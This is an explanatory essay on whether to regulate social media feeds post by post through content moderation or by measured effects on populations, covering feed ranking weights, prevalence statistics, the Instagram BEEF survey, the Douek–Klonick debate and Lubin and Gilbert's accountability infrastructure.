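# Regulating Recommender Systems by Their Effects on Populations or by Individual Posts

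## How a feed is ranked and where its harms can be measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large for anyone to look through. Social media companies use recommenders to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that users see when they open the app. Music, film, news and shopping services use them too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that a recommender, unlike a search engine, usually works without a query. A large platform runs several recommenders at once, often with different goals, for the main feed, advertisements, suggested accounts and notifications.

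Companies and governments have mostly tried to control what people see through content moderation: reviewing individual posts against written rules and removing, labelling or demoting those that break them. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, proposed instead limiting a platform's measured effects on groups of people. Which approach makes more sense depends partly on how a feed works. Someone could read every post in a feed, find each one permissible, and still know little about how months of scrolling through that feed affect a person.

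### From a pool of posts to a feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by sixteen experts including Lubin, describes four stages in building a feed. First, in moderation, the platform removes items that break its rules. The pool may still hold billions of items, so in candidate generation a fast method that needs little computation selects a smaller set that the user might plausibly want. In ranking, the system scores each candidate and sorts them by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other purposes, such as breaking up a run of posts from one source.

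To score a post, the system starts from signals, which are recorded facts about the user, the post and the moment, such as what the user watched yesterday, the topic of the video and the time of day. A model uses these signals to estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share, watch or hide the post. Recorded behaviour of this kind is called engagement. A formula, which engineers call the value model, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. The company sets the weights. Some platforms use a neural network that produces the score directly, but staff still have to assign values to past likes, posts and follows before the network can learn from them.

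Most large feeds are ranked chiefly for engagement. Behaviour is easier to record in bulk than survey answers, and a service that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. Companies still have different goals. TikTok's two main measures are time spent and retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. The computer scientist Laura Edelson notes that services built to maximise viewing time, such as YouTube, tend to recommend low-intensity material, because people cut intense sessions short. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) treats this choice between active and passive use as one of four on which feeds vary, along with how narrowly they target each person's interests, how much unfamiliar material they introduce and how strongly they favour recent posts.

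Outsiders rarely get to see how a feed is ranked, but in August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code together with the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X says its feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers and ranks both with one model. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, the system gathers a few thousand candidates for each request, keeps 50 after scoring and displays 35. It keeps 15 extra because X checks whether it may show the posts after ranking them, and expects to drop some. Moderation on X is stricter for posts by strangers than for posts by accounts the user follows.

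After posts reach the screen, the platform records whether the user watches, skips, likes or argues with them, and these records become signals for selecting and scoring the next round of candidates. People who make posts also learn what gets distributed and produce more of it. A feed is therefore a loop in which the inputs depend in part on earlier outputs.

Engagement is an imperfect guide to what people want, and a feed that learns from it can repeat the error. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's algorithmic "For You" feed with the feed of accounts the user followed. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that fitted them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’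 Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), this happens because people respond to what angers them as well as to what they like, and the system counts both responses as interest and supplies more of the same. The study covers one platform and relies on survey answers about personal values, so it is better evidence of a gap between two measures of preference than of harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed uses only two predictions, a like and a comment, and has two posts to put in order for one user. For Post A the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. For Post B it predicts 5% and 3%. The score is

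score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

and the result depends on the weights:

| Weight of a like | Weight of a comment | Score of Post A | Score of Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 | A |

The order reverses even though nobody has edited, removed or labelled either post and the predictions about the user are the same in both rows. The posts tie when a comment weighs 2.5 times as much as a like, and B ranks first above that ratio.

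X's weights lie well above it. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports Business Insider's reading of the August code: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for a share in which the user copies the post's link. If a comment counts as a reply, Post A scores 0.10 with these weights and Post B scores 0.175. The weights multiply a forecast about one viewer, not a count of other people's actions, so they don't imply that one actual reply is worth ten actual likes. Some weights are large partly because the actions are rare, and without a large multiplier their tiny probabilities would barely affect the sum.

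Weights can also be negative. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Peter Mick, who follows each release of the code, puts the August weight for tapping "not interested" at −43.2. If Post B has a one-in-five-hundred chance of that reaction, it loses 0.086, which drops its score to 0.089, below Post A's. By early December 2026, by his reading, the penalty had grown to −55.72 and the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order that this sum produces, and relative to a like the penalty had shrunk, from about 86 times the weight to about 79. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published after Twitter released an earlier formula in 2023, noted that platforms adjust their weights often. If a regulator had inspected X's weights in August, the findings would have been out of date by December.

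### Four levels at which to judge a feed

An investigator who suspects that a feed does harm can examine single posts, the pattern of exposure, the effect on one user and the effect on a population.

**The single post.** At this level, the investigator asks whether a post breaks the law or the platform's rules. These rules are output-based, meaning they apply to the individual items a system shows, and content moderation is the usual way to enforce them. They fit what Lubin and Gilbert call acute harm, which is injury that one person or system inflicts on another within a short time by a discrete act. Examples include a threat and a post that urges someone to hurt himself.

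The usual measure at this level is prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. If a platform records 10 million views in a day and 5,000 of them are of such posts, prevalence is 0.05%. Counting views makes more sense than counting posts, because a vile video that nobody saw did less damage than one that a million people watched. But prevalence is an average over all users. If all 5,000 views came from a small group of users who made 100,000 views between them, one in twenty of that group's views would be of a rule-breaking post. Permitted posts also never count toward prevalence, however often they recur in a feed.

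The **exposure pattern** is the mix, order and repetition of what one user sees over time. A single dieting video breaks no rule, but forty in one evening may harm someone with an eating disorder, and reviewing the videos one by one would not reveal that. Stray and colleagues discuss a similar case and ask whether a platform that can infer the disorder may, or even must, override the user's expressed wish to see such videos. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites experiments in which researchers opened accounts posing as minors and kept engaging with harmful material, after which the platforms recommended a good deal more of it. Tests like these show how the software responds to a certain behaviour, but not how many real teenagers behave that way.

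Engineers already intervene at this level for their own reasons. X's model scores each candidate post independently, and later steps adjust the set as a whole. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, and a further step holds back posts that are too similar to each other. X applies these limits on repetition to posts that break no rule.

Many disputes about feeds concern exposure patterns. US state legislators introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, and bills in many states would have let users opt out of algorithmic ranking, usually in favour of a newest-first order. Such a bill changes the order in which people see posts without requiring anyone to judge individual posts or measure effects on users. It belongs with design and process duties, which are rules on features such as autoplay or on procedures such as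 risk assessment.

**The effect on one user.** The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists compulsive use, lost sleep and lower well-being as harms that can come from using a product "even if no particular item is objectionable". It is hard to prove that a feed caused such harms because nobody can observe the same person over the same year with and without it. If a girl's sleep got worse, the feed may have caused it, or trouble at school may have, or she may have scrolled at night because she was already sleeping badly. Stray and colleagues note more generally that the effects of a recommender are hard to disentangle from what users create, watch and share across several platforms.

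**The effect on a population.** Lubin and Gilbert define a population as a group of people who are in a similar situation because of location or another shared attribute, such as age, and whom platforms influence in similar ways. Girls aged 13 to 15 in one country would be an example. Structural harm to a population builds up over time through exposure to a series of damaging items or to a system, and appears as adverse effects on that population. Outcome-based rules address this harm by regulating a system's total effect on the people exposed to it. Population health, which Lubin and Gilbert want to protect, covers both the level of health in a group and its distribution. The distribution matters because the average can stay the same while half the group improves and the other half gets worse.

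Researchers can also use groups to supply the missing comparison. In a randomised experiment, they assign people by chance, say half to the current feed and half to an altered one. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should resemble each other on average in everything else, including temperament and troubles at home. If they later differ by more than luck would readily produce, that is evidence that the feed caused the difference. The result is an average, so it does not show which members gained or lost.

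Companies do something similar when they keep a holdout group, a set of randomly chosen users who stay on an old version of a product while everyone else gets the new one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to continuously run holdouts of 12 months or longer, publish the aggregate results and submit them to an independent audit. The length matters because a trial of a week or two will pick up a change in clicks but could easily miss a slow change in mood. A holdout can't detect harm that both versions do equally, because it only measures the difference between them.

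Researchers usually report such a difference as an effect size, in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly how far a typical person lies from the average. If scores on a well-being questionnaire have an SD of 5 points and the two groups differ by half a point, the effect size is 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped measure, a fall of that size puts the average member of the worse-off group at about the 46th percentile of the other group instead of the 50th. Nobody would notice a change this small in a friend, but that doesn't settle whether it matters across tens of millions of people.

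Ordinary experiments miss some effects because users affect one another. If a new ranking makes half the users angrier, the other half will read their replies, so the comparison group is affected too. Statisticians call this interference. The problem is most severe for harms to a whole society, such as damage to public trust, because they arise between people and can be hard to reverse. The European Union's Digital Services Act calls society-wide dangers systemic risks and requires very large platforms to assess and reduce them.

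## The case for judging individual posts

A feed is easiest to judge one post at a time, because most of the evidence is on the screen. Judging each post against a written rule also protects the person who posts. Suppose a platform removes a woman's video under a rule against encouraging self-starvation. She can read the rule and the reason for the removal, and reply that the video is about recovering from anorexia. A second reviewer can then check the video against the rule and reverse the decision. Now suppose the platform instead has to keep the well-being of teenage girls above some level, and does this by showing fewer videos about food. Her audience shrinks, but nobody has accused her of anything, so she has nothing to contest. Platforms already treat authors this way when they demote posts. *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations* (Gahntz, 2023) notes that platforms usually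 publish their takedown policies but say little about what they demote.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor who later became a leading critic of post-by-post moderation, wrote in 2020 that nearly every country with free speech expects restrictions to be "specified clearly in advance, applied consistently, and subject to careful scrutiny". Another law professor, Klonick (2023), quotes the passage against her in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. In that spirit, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to hear users' appeals.

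Rules about individual posts can also be applied immediately. Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Over 2 million concerned shared photos and videos of abuse, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes cases where a child appears to be in immediate danger. Running a year-long holdout experiment before acting on such cases would be absurd. These acts are wrong in themselves, and a finding that average well-being had not changed would not excuse them.

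Software can handle much of the review of known material by hashing, which means computing a short fingerprint of each upload and comparing it with the fingerprints of banned files. The method is fast, but people can evade it by altering the files. After a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook took down the original video fairly quickly and added its hash to the database. Klonick recounts that for days afterwards, trolls uploaded copies altered just enough to avoid a match, while staff worked around the clock to track down the copies and devise a better system.

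A rule about posts also makes it clear whom to hold responsible. If a man threatens a senator in a comment, the platform can delete it and suspend him without having to show that its ranking made users angrier on average. Even Lubin and Gilbert accept moderation as the remedy for this kind of acute harm.

Limited recent evidence suggests that enforcement matters. Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change, and found a steep rise in violent threats. This comparison can't separate the effect of the policy from that of other events in American politics that year. Meta also reported increases in some categories. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook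 views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed this partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its effort to reduce enforcement mistakes, which it said it had cut by half.

### How companies keep score

Companies report four main kinds of number about moderation: prevalence, removals, errors and appeals.

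In its *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), Meta said that prevalence, the share of views that are of violating posts, gives the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?" Staff estimate it by labelling the posts in a sample of views. Violations are rare, so a precise estimate needs a large sample. If the true figure is 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain five violations on average, and could easily contain two or nine. Reviewers would need to label about 770,000 views to estimate the figure to within a tenth of its value.

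Companies therefore sample more heavily where violations are more likely, then give each of those views less weight so that the estimate still describes the whole platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this, using a machine-learning model to help choose the sample and a large language model to label it. Where violations are too rare to estimate even this way, Meta publishes only an upper limit on their prevalence.

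| Meta's figures | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, share of views, Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.09–0.10% |
| Violent and graphic content, share of views, Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Share of removals that were correct, Q3 2025 | over 90% | over 87% |
| Share of removals that were correct, first half of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the rise in violent content to world events. It credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% over the same two quarters. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to a change in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. An outsider who saw only the two figures would have concluded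 that nudity was becoming more common on Instagram.

Removal counts are even harder to interpret. Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 1.4 billion a year earlier and 687 million in a quarter in between. The changes could reflect how many fakes people made or how many Meta caught. Meta also said its systems found 99.9% of the accounts before any user reported them. This "proactive rate" covers only accounts that Meta caught. If software finds 999 fakes, a user reports one and another thousand go unnoticed, the proactive rate is still 99.9%.

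Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a newer statistic for Meta. It is useful because it reflects the harm moderation does to people who broke no rule. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers re-examine a sample of the posts the company acted on. About one removal in ten turns out to be a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, that limit would still allow for almost 200 million mistakes.

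Appeals don't reliably show where the mistakes are, because the people who appeal are not a fair sample. In an interview for Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), Douek cited an early Oversight Board report in which appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed outnumbered appeals to remove someone else's post by 20 to one. She pointed out that nobody thinks Facebook is 20 times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up. People appeal more often about their own posts because they care more about them.

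### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier performs poorly when violations are rare. If 500 of a million posts (0.05%) break a rule, a classifier that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts will flag 475 violations and 9,995 posts that broke no rule.

- It correctly flags 0.95 × 500 = 475 posts.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,500 = 9,995 posts.
- The share of flagged posts that break the rule is 475 / (475 + 9,995), or about 4.5%.

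Although the classifier judges 99% of posts correctly, more than 95% of the posts it flags are permitted. Permitted posts outnumber violating ones by about 2,000 to one, so a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. To reach the 91% precision that Meta reports, with the same share of violating posts and the same 95% catch rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 47 of the 999,500 permitted posts.

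A company can get closer to that in several ways. It can send flagged posts to a second check. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 451 violations and 100 innocent posts, and precision would rise to about 82%. That independence is an optimistic assumption, since a joke that fools the software may also fool a tired reviewer. The company can also set a stricter threshold for flagging posts, but more violations would get through. Hash matching mostly avoids flagging innocent posts because an innocent photo very rarely has the same fingerprint as a banned one, which is one reason the case for post-level rules is strongest for child abuse images.

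The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that platforms have moved from treating each post as a matter of individual right to weighing speech against other interests, and that rules at this scale can only work probabilistically. She therefore sees choosing a moderation policy as choosing which errors to prefer. Facebook has done this openly around elections and before the verdict in the trial over George Floyd's murder, when it temporarily tightened enforcement and slowed the spread of posts, accepting that this would affect more innocent ones. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) collects examples of moderation rules catching innocent posts, such as a ban on mask advertisements that blocked volunteers sewing masks and a purge of Holocaust denial that also removed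 history videos.

Better models will shrink these errors. No classifier, however good, will flag a post that the rules allow.

### What prevalence leaves out

If a teenager watches 200 videos a day and 60 of them are permitted videos about losing weight, she sees 420 weight-loss videos in a week. None counts as a violating view, but all add to the total number of views, so they make the platform look very slightly safer by the company's main measure.

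Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta document on posts that display or judge bodies, or concern disordered eating. According to 段智恆's summary of the Reuters report for the Taiwanese site cnyes, Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts these teenagers had seen over three months. Among the 223 who said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, such posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, against 3.3% for the others. The posts did not break Instagram's rules. Tech360.tv adds that Meta's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive material. This is roughly what one would expect of tools that look for violations.

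The researchers said this was a correlation. Girls who already feel bad about their bodies may look for such posts, and a feed that learns from behaviour would then show them more. Meta's spokesman said the work showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta was aligning what teenagers see with the standards of a PG-13 film. The study can't establish whether the feed harmed anyone, but it does show that vulnerable users can see a very different mix of posts from their peers.

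A platform could extend the post-by-post approach to cover sequences. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare posts two at a time and move the more harmful ones to the end of a list of 20. This re-ranking takes order into account and deletes nothing. One of their measures is how much of the list a user gets through before reaching the first, second or third harmful item. But that measure still depends on a yes-or-no label for each item, so a list of 20 diet videos, each labelled harmless, would get a perfect score.

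### The Instagram survey

The most direct test of prevalence as a measure of safety came from inside Meta. Arturo Bejar ran Facebook's user-safety engineering from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. The team ran a recurring survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF (The Record gives the name as "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback"). It covered about 238,000 users and asked what had happened to them in the previous seven days, so nobody had to decide whether a post had broken a rule.

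In October 2021 Bejar emailed the results to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that, according to the email, 51% of users said each week that they had had a bad experience on Instagram. Of those, 1% reported the content, and 2% of the reports led to its removal. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content taken down.

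Among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% said they had been bullied in the past week, 39.4% that they had experienced negative comparison, and 24.4% that they had received unwanted advances. The research team later cut the last figure to 13%. The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* also describes the data differently, reporting that just over a fifth of under-16s felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts, well below the 39.4%. Because the figures vary this much with wording and processing, they are better evidence that these problems are common than of exactly how common they are.

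By comparison, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook in early 2025 at 0.07–0.08% of views. The platform and the year are different, but the gap is a factor of several hundred. Bejar takes it as proof that the company measures the wrong thing. Part of the gap, though, arises because Meta's figure is a share of views and the others are shares of people, so both can be accurate. Someone who sees 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week, and at 0.075% about one of them will be a violation. If violations fell at random, about 65% of such users would see at least one in a week.

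The rest of the gap comes from what prevalence excludes. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) specifies that the measure leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so it doesn't count a sexual message sent there by a stranger to a 14-year-old. Posts that Meta's policies permit account for more of the gap. Bejar testified that by 2015 his team at Facebook knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. For example, an unflattering photo or a picture of a party can be cruel to one person in a way that nobody else would recognize.

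Meta replied to the testimony that surveys of users' perceptions were one part of its safety work (Fortune, 2023). The survey has limits as evidence about recommender systems. It recorded what people remembered, included unpleasantness that no rule could or should prevent, and did not compare ranking methods. Many of the experiences it counted were the acts of particular people, which a post-level rule could address if users thought them worth reporting. Bejar calls the existing rules and punishments necessary but not sufficient, and wants regulators to make companies run such surveys and publish the results every quarter.

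Bejar's findings also weaken the claim that judging posts puts responsibility where it belongs. In research that Facebook repeated several times, about 90% of people whose posts had been reported thought their intent was positive or neutral, 6% knew that the post might upset someone, and 4% meant to provoke. Removing a post treats all of them as rule-breakers. Bejar found that most would change their behaviour if someone told them, privately and politely, how their posts had affected others.

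### Douek's critique and Klonick's reply

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, made the most influential legal argument against the post-by-post model. She criticises what she calls the standard picture, in which a platform works like a court system. It passes rules, moderators apply them to one post after another, and dissatisfied users appeal. She thinks this picture is misleading because platforms make their most important decisions before any moderator sees a post, when they decide what to amplify, which errors to risk and which outside bodies to consult. Some decisions don't concern content at all. Russian operatives trying to influence the 2016 American election spread a good deal of innocuous material, including Bernie Sanders colouring books, and the way their accounts worked together gave them away.

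Laws built on the standard picture give users more notice, explanations and appeals. Douek calls the result accountability theatre. She told Hendrix that Facebook had probably made some 300,000 takedown decisions while they were talking, and that correcting a few of them months later would do little for the accuracy of the rest. She said the companies' reports on removals left her "none the wiser about the health of the information ecosystem".

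Her remedies come from administrative law, the body of rules that governs public agencies. She would have platforms file annual moderation plans, submit to audits and separate the staff who enforce content rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth. She prefers this separation to an appeal after a lobbyist has already interfered.

Klonick agrees that moderation is a system and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, but she denies that scholars ever thought otherwise. Douek's footnote defining the standard picture lists eight works, and Klonick argues that several of them describe the complexity Douek accuses them of missing. The list includes Klonick's own 2018 article, which stated that the vast majority of moderation was automatic. The quotations support Klonick on this point, but the dispute is about how Douek describes earlier scholarship, and Douek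 could concede it without giving up her view of the laws.

Klonick also raises objections that matter more for regulation. She argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, so a systemic approach has no reason to discard them, and that if reform is treated as a choice between old and new, users could lose protections that advocates fought hard to win. She also doubts that audits and compliance reports would avoid becoming theatre, citing Ethan Bernstein's research in factories, which found that closer observation can lead workers to hide what they do. Finally, she objects to Douek's proposal that a government agency oversee the "quality" of moderation, a standard that Douek admits is contested. Klonick thinks it would be dangerous to democracy to give officials that power over the least visible part of speech governance.

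Appeals and random samples serve different purposes. An appeal gives the woman whose recovery video vanished a reason and a second look, which no statistic can do. But the people who appeal are so unrepresentative that a random sample, like the one behind Meta's precision figure, is a much better way to learn how often the platform errs. Companies can use both, and some do.

Douek's proposals do not lead to outcome-based regulation, however. She has misgivings about the EU's Digital Services Act because it ties risk assessments to dangers to society, which she thinks are very hard to evaluate and which an American law could not constitutionally target. She would rather have platforms assess what might stop them from enforcing their own rules. A company could pass that assessment while a 14-year-old's feed kept filling with weight-loss videos that its rules allow.

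## The case for regulating effects on populations

Nathaniel Lubin directed digital strategy in the Obama White House, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert works on AI ethics. Their 2023 white paper calls for "accountability infrastructure", meaning the measures, experiments, staff and procedures a society needs to find out whether a platform harms a population, and to make it stop. To judge a girl's feed, they would compare large groups of girls who use the app and see whether the feed leaves them worse off, even if every video in it obeys the rules.

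The case for regulating effects on populations rests partly on the fact that a small change in an average can affect many people. Suppose 20% of teenage girls score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire, and a new version of a feed worsens the average score by 0.1 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the share above the cut-off rises to about 23%. Among a million girls, that is roughly 29,000 more whose symptoms warrant further assessment. Nobody could identify the additional girls, because most of those above the cut-off would have been there anyway, and no moderator would find a post to remove. Comparing a large group that uses the new version with one that uses the old could still reveal the change.

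### What would change

Lubin and Gilbert contrast two paradigms:

| | Attention economy | Accountability infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | User attention | Population health |
| Where harm lies | Acute, in outputs | Structural, in outcomes |
| Basis for governing | Rules | Empirical evidence |
| Means of intervening | Content moderation | Constraints on the system's behaviour |

The two regimes are less distinct in practice than the columns suggest. Content moderation also uses an empirical measure, prevalence, and a duty not to worsen depression scores would be a rule. The regimes differ mainly in what prompts action, which is a post that fits a forbidden description under content moderation and a measured change in a group of people under accountability infrastructure.

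Regulating effects on populations would leave companies free to maximise engagement, profit or anything else unless someone demonstrates a serious harm. Lubin and Gilbert set the standard for structural harm so high that they expect most products to pass easily.

Lubin and Gilbert attribute structural harm to feedback between users, ranking and the company's drive for growth, "not content itself". Suppose a girl compares herself with the people in her feed and feels worse. If feeling worse makes her scroll more, the system treats the extra scrolling as interest and shows her more of the same, which lowers her mood further. They propose a second loop that works like a circuit breaker. The company would calculate measures of harm alongside engagement, and those measures would limit how far it could optimise for engagement.

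This account is plausible, but the white paper describes the feedback loop more than it demonstrates it. One of its main pieces of evidence is Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, in which the company changed the mix of emotional posts that users saw, so the result is evidence about the effects of posts as much as about feedback. Lubin has since co-written a study of how creators influence mass politics. In the podcast *What's Influencing Politics Online?* (2026), DiResta, Lubin and colleagues treat a platform's algorithms and the trusted voices on it as two different layers of influence.

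Regulators can measure a feed's effects on a population without knowing which part of the feed causes them. If users on a new version become more depressed than a random holdout group, the new version caused the difference, whether through its ranking, its layout or the posts it favours. Interference between the groups can distort this comparison. If a ranking change leads creators to make crueller videos, some will reach the holdout users too, and the experiment will understate the damage.

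### Acting before the mechanism is known

Lubin and Gilbert take their model from the nineteenth-century fight against epidemics. When cholera struck London in 1854, many authorities still believed in miasma theory, which held that disease spread through foul air. The physician John Snow traced infections to a contaminated water pump on Broad Street. Lubin and Gilbert credit him with the first natural experiment in public health, meaning a comparison set up by circumstances rather than by a researcher. Knowing where people were catching cholera was enough to act on, even though Snow knew nothing about the organism that causes it.

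Proponents of regulating effects on populations conclude that a regulator can act without a full theory of how feeds affect the mind, as long as it has reliable ways to observe causal connections and institutions that can respond before those connections are fully explained.

In the summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that London commissioned Joseph Bazalgette to build a modern sewer system. Much of the demand for sanitation came from disgust at the smell, and leading reformers such as Edwin Chadwick and Florence Nightingale believed in miasma, the theory that foul air causes disease. The theory was wrong, but the sewers happened to remove the real cause by carrying waste away from the water supply. A regulator who acts on a mistaken theory of social media may choose a remedy that doesn't work, which is a reason to check the results of every intervention.

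Lubin and Gilbert (2022) concede in a conference poster, *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems*, that checking results was easier for Victorian public health reformers. They note that the reformers had a clear definition of the problem (mortality) and structured data (the census), whereas platforms operate on a larger and more opaque scale. Everyone agreed that the Victorian goal was to prevent mass death, and officials could count deaths, but people disagree about what a good feed would do, and no census records how feeds affect their users.

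The analogy has other weaknesses. Lubin and Gilbert compare posts to water, apps to pumps and feedback loops to the risk of infection. But the Broad Street pump was dangerous because its water was contaminated, which in the analogy would put the danger in the posts. People who used the pump also drew the same water, while every user gets a different feed. Cholera can't occur without its bacterium, but teenagers were depressed long before social media. Unlike the bacterium, feeds also give many people enjoyment, so a regulator has to weigh that against the harm.

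The analogy is a good reason to investigate before anyone understands the mechanism, but it doesn't show that feeds are harmful. Lubin and Gilbert place the study of platforms at only the second of four historical stages, in which new evidence suggests causal connections that are still unsettled.

### What to measure

Lubin and Gilbert set three tests for a metric. It must be actionable, so that product teams can use it while changing the product and not only in a later audit. It must be critical, meaning that it tracks a specific outcome in a defined population that is serious enough to justify binding limits. It must be comparable, meaning that it is simple and standard enough to use across features and products.

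They would start with mental health and social trust, and would prefer that a panel of experts choose the final measures. One candidate for mental health is the PHQ-2, a questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt down or hopeless, and how often they have had little interest or pleasure in things. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. The PHQ-8 adds six questions on topics such as sleep, appetite and concentration. Other options include a five-question screen for eating disorders and a tool that asks users to pick which of 25 photographs best fits their mood. Volunteers could also share sleep and heart rate data from their phones and fitness devices.

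Researchers usually measure trust with the general trust question, which asks respondents whether they trust others in general or think it is wiser to be wary of them. The Pew Research Center also asks whether people mostly try to be fair and whether they mostly try to help others.

Lubin and Gilbert call both goals apolitical, which is more convincing for depression than for trust. No political side wants teenagers to be sadder, but how much people should trust each other depends on how trustworthy they are. A feed that exposed real corruption might serve the public while lowering trust. Trust metrics can't be used to distinguish that decline from a harmful one.

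### The authors' own trials

One of the two authors had already encountered this problem while running randomised trials with Fellow Americans, a nonprofit that makes and tests persuasive online content. The researchers showed each treatment group a piece of digital content and a control group something neutral and unrelated, then compared the responses. They wanted to know whether exposure to content has measurable effects, and weren't trying to reproduce a feed.

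In late 2020 and early 2021 the group tested messages urging Americans to follow public health advice on COVID-19. Many of them shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount compared with the control groups. The most effective ones showed health workers, especially nurses, describing emergency rooms and how other people's rule-breaking had made things worse. But these messages also lowered measures of social trust. The group later found messages built around success stories that persuaded people without the same loss of trust, and recommended those. Lubin and Gilbert think the original messages may well have been worth using in a pandemic, even though they lowered trust.

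In February 2021, the group and the testing company Swayable tested 25 Super Bowl commercials. Viewers' opinions of a brand's social effects correlated very strongly (0.87) with their intention to buy, though this finding is about selling, not harm. The effects on trust varied much more. Optimistic stories told by ordinary Americans tended to raise trust, but the commercials had neutral or slightly negative effects on some measures of trust in institutions. Lubin and Gilbert say there is too little data for broad conclusions.

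Lubin and Gilbert give no sample sizes for either set of trials, nor the size of any change in trust, so it's unclear whether the nurses' videos made a large difference or a barely detectable one. The participants also saw isolated pieces of content in a controlled setting, and Lubin and Gilbert expect the effects to fade with time. The trials support the modest claim that a survey can detect a change in trust after someone watches a video. They fit less well with the idea that feedback rather than content causes the harm, because the content lowered trust without any ranking.

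### Three ways to run the test

Platforms already run randomised experiments on most changes, mainly to see whether engagement rises. Lubin and Gilbert would add measures of harm to these experiments in three settings.

A company usually releases a new feature, such as a different recommender, to a small share of users in a few places and expands the release if the results look good. Evaluators would survey people with and without the feature during this rollout. If the rollout included too few users to give a clear answer, they would test again after the wider release, much as drug companies run trials in sequence.

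Most changes are smaller, and teams make them continuously. Product teams often keep a holdout group to measure the combined effect of their work, and Lubin and Gilbert would have them measure harm in the same groups at least once a quarter. A team could then offset a change that increased harm with one that reduced it, because no change would have to pass on its own.

In the simplest design, the company tests the whole product by periodically comparing a random holdout group, drawn from all its users, with everyone else. This works for almost any platform, but it can't show which change caused a bad result. The remedy is therefore to roll the product back to the last tested version, which would undo any improvements made since then along with the mistakes.

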